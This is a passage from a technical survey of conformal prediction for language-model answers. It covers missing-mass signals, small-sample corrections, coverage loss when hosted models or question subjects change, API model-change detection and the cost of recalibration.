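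| 60% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 70% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 48% | 41% | 40% |

At 60% coverage, CPQ's new scores account for more of the improvement than adaptive sampling does, but at 80% they add almost nothing. The simpler set-building rule also uses the estimated missing mass to place the label, so this comparison can't show whether the estimate itself is useful.

At the 60% target, full CPQ used the label less often than fixed sampling, but its sets contained more named answers on average (3.47 versus 0.85). Full CPQ's average then fell to 1.70 at the 80% target, which is unexpected because a higher threshold can only add answers to a set under the published rule. The average may leave out sets with the label, or the sampling may have changed between targets.

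The choice of clustering method made little difference. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, four ways of grouping answers gave label rates between 42% and 44%.

### Does the label appear on the right questions?

Coverage figures that count the label hide how reliable the other sets are. A set with the label always counts as covered, so every miss falls on a set without it. If overall coverage is C and a share L of the sets has the label, the share of label-free sets that contain the correct answer is

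(C − L)/(1 − L)

Applied to CPQ's published averages, this gives:

| Task | Target | Actual coverage | Sets with the label | Label-free sets with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 70% | 70% | 20% | 63% |
| Shapes | 80% | 81% | 52% | 60% |
| Shapes | 90% | 90% | 76% | 58% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 61% |
| Dates | 80% | 81% | 47% | 64% |
| Dates | 90% | 90% | 72% | 64% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 70% | 69% | 18% | 62% |
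| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 80% | 79% | 40% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95% | 16% | 94% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 96% | 48% | 92% |

When a user asks for 90% coverage on the shapes task, one question in four gets a set with no label, and these sets are wrong about 42% of the time. A user who sees a short list of shapes with no label would reasonably expect a much lower error rate.

The last column hardly changes as more sets include the label, whereas it should rise if the label is being added to the questions where sampling failed. On shapes, the share of sets with the label grows from a fifth to three quarters, and the remaining sets get slightly less reliable. Adding the label to random questions would produce about the same pattern. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, and the query budgets may differ between rows, but they suggest that missing mass did little to identify the failures.

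CPQ's advantage over the other two methods may therefore come mainly from adding every sampled answer to the set before adding any label. Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen can instead filter out a correct answer and then need the label to make up for it.

### What the model might still say

Missing mass might not predict failure, because it measures how likely the model is to produce an answer not yet seen, and that answer needn't be correct.

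On the museum question from CAELUM's experiments, Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times, but the correct answer was Amsterdam. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero and the label gets a score of 2, the worst possible. CPQ would therefore add the label to this question last, although the correct answer is missing.

The opposite error is also possible. If a user asks for the name of a Norwegian composer, the model might give a different correct answer in nearly every sample. The missing mass is then close to 1, and the label gets a very good score even though it isn't needed.

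Good–Turing estimation is better suited to problems where the samples are correct answers. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) studies classification where a new case may belong to a class absent from the calibration data. It sets aside part of the allowed error rate for unseen classes and caps that part at the Good–Turing estimate. Its singletons are classes that appear once among the true labels, so they indicate how often the next true label will be new. CPQ counts singletons among the model's own answers, and these indicate the same thing only if the model's answers follow the true probabilities.

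### A direct test of the signal

Azizi tested the idea in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measuring how well various signals identify questions whose correct answer is absent from the samples. The test covered 29 combinations of model and dataset.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Good–Turing missing mass | 0.550 |
| 1 minus the frequency of the largest cluster | 0.585 |
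| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.649 |
| Disagreement among answers to the same wording | 0.696 |
| CAELUM's trained detector | 0.780 |

The Good–Turing estimate came last, barely better than guessing and slightly worse than the frequency of the largest cluster, which takes no special theory. A user would have had to flag every question to catch 90% of the failures with it, presumably because many failures had no singletons.

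Azizi also tested CPQ's rule for building sets at a 90% coverage target. The rule added the label to 85% of questions, and coverage including the label was 98.7%. When the label appeared, the correct answer was absent from the samples 38% of the time. The correct answer was absent for roughly 35% of all questions, so adding the label at random would have been right nearly as often. CAELUM's detector added the label to 46% of questions and was right for 57% of them, with coverage of 92.4%.

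In 24 of the 29 combinations, CPQ's rule added the label to every set, probably because of ties. Calibration questions like the museum question, with no correct sample and no singletons, all score 2. If they make up more than about a tenth of the calibration questions, the 90% threshold is also 2, and the rule adds the label to every set. Breaking the ties at random would have lowered coverage to about 90% and added fewer labels, as it does for multiple-choice options that get no votes.

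The comparison wasn't a full test of CPQ. Azizi drew exactly 50 answers per question and left out CPQ's adaptive sampling, which accounted for some of the gains in Noorani and colleagues' tests. The 50 answers came from five different wordings of each question, so they weren't independent draws from one distribution, as Good–Turing estimation assumes. A fairly low temperature of 0.5 also made singletons rarer. The models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

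CAELUM's detector also had an advantage over the Good–Turing estimate, which needs no training. Azizi trained the detector on failures from the other combinations of model and dataset, so its training data could include the same questions answered by a different model. Still, an AUROC of 0.55 fits CPQ's own results, where the label-free sets barely improved as the label spread.

### How large the estimation error is

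Even as a measure of what the model might say next, the Good–Turing estimate is imprecise at the sample sizes people can afford. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculate its mean squared error for the least favorable distribution of answers. For large n the error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of samples. They also prove that no estimator can have a worst-case error below about 0.25/n. Taking square roots gives the typical error in percentage points:

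| Samples | Good–Turing, worst case | Lower limit for any estimator's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | 17–18 | 11 |
| 30 | 14 | 9 |

These figures apply a large-sample formula to small samples, so they are only approximate. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula that depends on the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons. With the counts from the Noether example, the mean squared error is

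1/10 × (2 × 1/10 + 3/10 × 7/10) = 0.041

and its square root is 0.20. The estimated missing mass is therefore 30%, give or take about 20 points.

Thirty samples per question are too few for a useful high-probability guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a bound that holds for any distribution, but with 30 samples and 95% confidence it guarantees only that the estimate is within 96 percentage points of the truth. Narrowing that to ten points would take about 2,600 sampled answers to a single question.

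Estimation error doesn't affect CPQ's coverage, but it makes the label's placement more random, so more sets need it to reach the target.

### Corrections for small samples

Two recent papers try to get more information from a few samples by estimating the semantic alphabet size, the number of different meanings the model could express in reply to a question. A simple version uses the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, M. If the k observed clusters account for the remaining 1 − M of the probability, the alphabet size is about k/(1 − M). For the Noether samples this is 5/0.7, or about seven possible answers, of which about two haven't appeared yet.

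This estimate breaks down if all the samples differ, because M is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* combines it with a second estimate based on how strongly the sampled answers entail one another. The combined version uses the larger of the two, or only the second if every sample is different. According to the paper, some older alternatives use doubletons and are undefined when there aren't any. CPQ's gain estimate has a related weakness, since it falls to zero when there are no doubletons.

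The paper used the combined estimate to correct semantic entropy computed from ten samples, then compared the result with a reference value computed from 100 samples and token probabilities. The correction had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of five open-weight models and four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of biomedical questions, the error was 1.68 without correction, 1.06 with an older correction based on Good–Turing coverage, and 0.80 with the new one.

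Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, use a different correction that they call SHADE. It estimates the missing mass from both singletons and doubletons:

M = (1 − 2.08/n^0.7) × singletons/n + 4.1/n^1.7 × doubletons

For the Noether samples this gives 0.26 instead of 0.30. If all ten samples differed, it would give about 0.59 instead of 1, so the alphabet size would stay finite. The formula needs at least three samples, since with one or two the weight on singletons is negative. SHADE then combines the resulting alphabet size with a measure of how the answers relate in meaning.

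The next table gives the average error in the estimated number of meanings, with 100 samples as the reference.

| Method | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the clusters | 4.18 | 3.65 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| Good–Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| Singletons and doubletons | 3.60 | 3.30 | 2.48 | 1.42 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 2.05 | 1.14 |

Doubletons alone barely improve the plain Good–Turing estimate. Most of SHADE's improvement comes from comparing meanings and from how it combines the two estimates. With ten samples, SHADE is still off by three meanings on average.

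More accurate estimates also did little to help identify wrong answers. With five samples, SHADE's average AUROC for detecting incorrect answers was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. With ten samples, uncorrected entropy did better, at 0.705 compared with SHADE's 0.694. Pan and colleagues remark that detection depends on more than counting meanings accurately. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports better results, with its combined estimate among the top detectors, but warns that such measures track diversity of meaning and that a model can be confidently wrong.

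Neither paper builds prediction sets. A user could put either estimate of missing mass into CPQ without losing the guarantee, as long as they apply the same rule to calibration and test questions. That might reduce some of the noise in where the label appears, but it wouldn't help with the museum question. Fifty samples that contain only Antwerp and Madrid have no singletons or doubletons, so the corrected formula also gives a missing mass of zero.

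## When calibration stops holding on a hosted model

Conformal guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions and go to the same model. A provider can change a hosted model at any time, and users can start asking different questions. A threshold that gave 90% coverage last month may therefore give less today. The drop can't be detected from the prediction sets alone, because measuring coverage requires the correct answers.

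### How much coverage a change can cost

The largest possible loss of coverage depends on how far the distribution of scores has moved. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any single event. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that coverage is at least 1 − α minus this distance. The threshold covers at least 1 − α of questions from the old distribution, and because being covered is a single event, its probability under the new distribution can be lower by at most the total variation distance.

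Suppose a user samples ten answers per question and, using a threshold calibrated last month, keeps every answer that appears at least three times. The provider then changes the model.

| Votes for the correct answer | Last month | Today |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 to 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 1 or 2 | 6% | 9% |
| None | 4% | 7% |

The increases add up to 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 points, which is the total variation distance. The bound therefore guarantees only 75% coverage. Actual coverage is 55% + 29% = 84%, because most of the shift was between the first two rows, and the threshold still includes both. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also found the bound too pessimistic in simulations.

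The bound is of little use for monitoring. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the distance as impractical without knowing the two densities. A user could estimate it from vote counts, as in the table, but would need new questions with known answers, and could use those to measure coverage directly.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. If all samples for a question had gone to the same server, 84% of questions in that hour would have been unaffected, and 90% coverage could have fallen to 0.84 × 0.9, or about 76%. If the bug had instead hit each of 30 samples independently, nearly every question would have had some faulty replies,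 but only about five on average.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Choosing a fixed version would not have protected users, because Anthropic hadn't replaced the model.

### Detecting a changed model

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a hosted model with a trusted copy on the auditor's own computer. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The test works as follows:

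1. Send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once, and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score every reply by how unusual its words are for the local copy. The score averages the logarithm of each token's rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens.
3. Find where the API's reply falls among the 100 local replies. A reply that scores higher than 80 of them gets 0.8, and the test breaks ties at random.
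4. Check whether the 100 resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The audit takes 100 API requests of at most 30 output tokens each, plus 10,000 local replies. It detects large changes well but small ones poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save money. The table shows the probability of detection, averaged over cases where the provider uses the quantized model for anywhere from none to all of the replies.

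| Substitute | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8-bit version | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma were effectively undetectable, with scores near the 0.05 that a useless test would get from false alarms alone. Hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

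On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B from two providers in at least 96% of trials. Zhu and colleagues also ran an older test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which flagged one provider's Mistral-7B every time because each reply was missing a space at the start. The same formatting change could break exact matching in a conformal method if the user doesn't trim whitespace from the replies.

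The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, so nobody outside the provider can use it on GPT or Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses log probabilities instead of a local copy. It tracked 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the text of the replies. They look for prompts where two candidates for the reply's first token are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. To find them, they send very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that give different replies. They collect 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three new replies per prompt, or 15 requests, and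 measures the total variation distance between the new replies and the reference replies.

The method had an AUROC of 0.90 on a benchmark of deliberately altered open models, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier text-only method at the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 hosted models, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected Mistral-7B requests to a 14-billion-parameter model.

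The method works best at temperature 0, which users of GPT-6 Astra can't choose. It also detects changes too small to matter, such as a single step of fine-tuning, so an alarm is a reason to measure coverage, not proof that it has fallen. A daily test at the 5% level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses sequential tests, which let the user keep checking without accumulating false alarms this way.

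### When the questions change

Coverage can also fail on an unchanged model when the subject of the questions changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, calibrated LLaMA-3.1-8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and allowed a miss rate of 28%. On math questions the miss rate was 83%. Many prediction sets were empty, presumably because the model's sampled answers were more scattered in math and no option appeared often enough to pass the threshold set on psychology.

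SConU tries to identify such questions and refuse them. It measures the entropy of the samples for the new question and for each of the N calibration questions, then calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as much entropy) / (N + 1)

The test rejects a question if p is too low, and the model's answer is then withheld. If four of 99 calibration questions have at least as much entropy as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, which is below a cut-off of 0.1, so the question is refused. The entropy can be calculated from vote frequencies, so the test works on closed models. Wang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question for MMLU-Pro.

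After SConU's refusals, the miss rate in math was 15%. Before filtering, the prediction sets covered only 17 of every 100 math questions. If 85% of the remaining sets were correct, at most 17/0.85 = 20 of those 100 questions can have remained. SConU must therefore have refused at least 80% of the math questions, provided both miss rates come from the same prediction sets, as they appear to.

Refusal also changes what the guarantee means. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, coverage over all questions doesn't ensure coverage over a selected group. Suppose 1,000 new questions match the calibration set, 100 of their prediction sets miss the correct answer, and SConU refuses 100 questions. If none of the refused questions were among the misses, the miss rate among the other 900 would rise from 10% to 11.1%. In practice it will usually fall, because SConU refuses the questions on which the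 samples disagree most. The drawback is that, with a cut-off of 0.1, SConU can refuse up to 10% of ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off equal to α, so at α = 0.28 it can refuse up to 28% of them.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for a guarantee that holds for the selected questions. When a simple entropy limit selects the questions, the user can get this guarantee by fixing the limit on separate data and calibrating only on questions that pass it. This works if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, but it gives no guarantee for a new subject.

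The more serious weakness is that entropy measures how much the model's answers disagree, not whether they are wrong. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the entropy is 0, p is 1, and SConU accepts the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty when the model is mostly right on one and mostly wrong on the other.

SConU-Pro, the stricter version, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set would have been correct. This lowers the p-value, so the method refuses more questions. The false-refusal rate can then exceed the cut-off, although Wang and colleagues claim that it stays below. For example, if the ten calibration questions with the highest entropy all have incorrect sets, SConU-Pro refuses 20% of ordinary questions at a cut-off of 0.1.

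A check on the question's content could complement the entropy test, because a record of failures on similar questions might expose a confident mistake that entropy misses. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, find the labelled questions most similar to a new one. They then train a classifier on existing uncertainty scores, the similarities, and whether the model answered those similar questions correctly. The classifier consistently beat the original scores. It gives no conformal guarantee, but it could provide a score for a conformal method if the user trains it on separate data.

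### Scores from inside the model

*Beyond Surface Statistics* tests whether a better score would lose less coverage when the subject changes. It measures at each layer how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about its own answer, then adds up the reductions. Half of the final score comes from this sum and half from answer frequency.

The experiments used one MMLU-Pro subject for calibration and another for testing. Averaged over five open-weight models, the miss rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, and prediction sets averaged 1.80 options instead of 2.17. The benefit was much smaller when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject. On MedMCQA with Qwen-2.5-7B, the miss rate fell only from 23.2% to 22.6%, and set size from 1.70 to 1.63.

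These results suggest that scores based only on a model's output transfer less well between subjects than scores that also use its internal values. Frequency still has some value, since it makes up half of the better score. The paper gives no guarantee when the subject changes, and users of a closed model can't compute the half of the score that depends on internal values.

### Rewording the same question

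Rewording a question is a smaller shift than changing its subject, but it can still alter the prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) generate several paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. A small neural network uses the language model's internal values for each paraphrase to estimate the probability of every option. An option's nonconformity score is 1 minus its probability, averaged over the paraphrases.

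In the hardest test, calibration used the original questions, and only the new ones were reworded. The table gives the range over five benchmarks with six options per question, using Qwen3-8B and a 90% target.

| Score | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one wording | 88.6–91.4% | 1.6–3.4 |
| Token probabilities, averaged over paraphrases | 84.8–88.2% | 1.5–2.7 |
| Paraphrase-aware score | 92.1–95.9% | 1.0–2.3 |

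With rewording, the single-wording score's coverage fell at most 1.4 points below the target, a far smaller drop than the one caused by switching from psychology to math. Averaging token probabilities over paraphrases gave the lowest coverage.

Most of the reduction in set size came from the trained network. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on the original questions cut the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37. Adding paraphrases to its training lowered the average to 1.36, and averaging its output over six wordings lowered it to 1.33. Averaging over wordings also made the sets more stable, with about 16% fewer changes between the original question and its rewording.

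The main version of Xin and colleagues' method needs internal values and labelled training questions, but they also describe an API-only extension. One idea from their theory would suit a method based on votes. If the user passes both calibration and new questions through the same paraphraser before sampling, the original wording may stop mattering. This requires that paraphrasing a paraphrased question gives the same mix of wordings as paraphrasing the original. "Where did Emmy Noether die?" and "In which town did Emmy Noether pass away?" might well meet this condition. But "Where did Noether die?" leaves out her first name, which the paraphraser may not restore.

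### When the samples become too alike

Logit-free methods depend on variety among the samples, and a lower temperature reduces it. When a single token determines the answer, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a weak model gives these answers about where Noether died:

| Answer | Probability at 1 | Probability at 0.5 | Missing from ten samples at 1 | Missing from ten samples at 0.5 |
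|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 70% | 90.7% | almost never | almost never |
| Philadelphia | 20% | 7.4% | 11% | 46% |
| Bryn Mawr | 10% | 1.9% | 35% | 83% |

A threshold that admits any answer with at least one vote would include the correct answer 65% of the time at the higher temperature and 17% of the time at the lower one. To have a 95% chance of seeing "Bryn Mawr" at least once, the user would need 161 samples at the lower temperature, compared with 29 at the higher one. Recalibration would restore the guarantee only for coverage targets below the new, lower ceiling.

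CPQ's warning signal would not detect the problem. The average missing mass after ten samples falls from 5.6% to 5.0%, even though the correct answer is missing more than twice as often as before.

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, might similarly narrow the range of answers a model gives. In the LofreeCP experiments on TriviaQA, Su and colleagues had to allow much higher error rates for Vicuna, a fine-tuned model, than for Llama-2-13B. A narrower range could explain this, but Vicuna may also have phrased correct answers in ways that exact matching rejected.

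In Mouzouni's results for GPT-4.1, ten replies to an MMLU question seldom named more than one option, which is more direct evidence of how alike samples can be. The experiment didn't compare GPT-4.1 with an earlier stage of its training, so post-training may not be the cause. If a model's temperature is fixed, users could get more varied replies by varying the wording of the question, as long as they do the same during calibration.

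### Results on models that really are closed

Unlike LofreeCP, ConU, TRON, SAFER, GPS, CPQ and Mouzouni's ranking method have results on closed models, though newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. These experiments drew calibration and test questions from the same benchmarks or closely matched data. They show that the methods can run on closed models, but not how long a threshold stays valid.

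### A recalibration routine and its cost

Suppose a user wants 90% coverage, has 1,000 calibration questions and draws 30 samples per question. A reasonable routine would be:

1. Check for a changed model every day with Chauvin and colleagues' method, if the API allows a temperature of 0.
2. Every week, pick 100 recent questions at random, have a person supply the correct answers, and count how many prediction sets miss. If the true miss rate is still 10%, 16 or more misses will occur only about 4% of the time.
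3. If there are 16 or more misses, or the daily check finds a lasting change, sample all the calibration questions again and compute a new threshold. If users' questions have changed, replace the calibration questions first.
4. Recalculate the share of questions with no correct sample. If it is above 10%, no threshold can reach the target with sampled answers alone.

The weekly check would detect a rise in the miss rate to 20% about 87% of the time, but a rise to 15% only about 43% of the time. Smaller increases can therefore go unnoticed for several weeks. After a model change, the user can keep the calibration questions and their answers but not the old samples, which came from a different model.

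| Task | Calculation | Requests in a four-week month |
|---|---|---|
| Daily model check | 5 prompts × 3 replies × 28 days | 420 |
| Weekly coverage check | 100 questions × 30 samples × 4 weeks | 12,000 |
| One full recalibration | 1,000 questions × 30 samples | 30,000 |
| Total | | 42,420 |

Setting up the daily check takes another 250 reference replies and a search for suitable prompts. The search needed fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the APIs Chauvin and colleagues tested.

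A user who asks 10,000 questions a month makes 300,000 requests, and the routine adds about 14% to that. For a user who asks 500, the routine takes nearly three times as many requests as the questions themselves. That user could instead recalibrate on 200 questions with ten samples each, which takes only 2,000 requests. But long-run coverage would then vary by about two percentage points between calibration sets, and ten samples would miss more of the rare answers.
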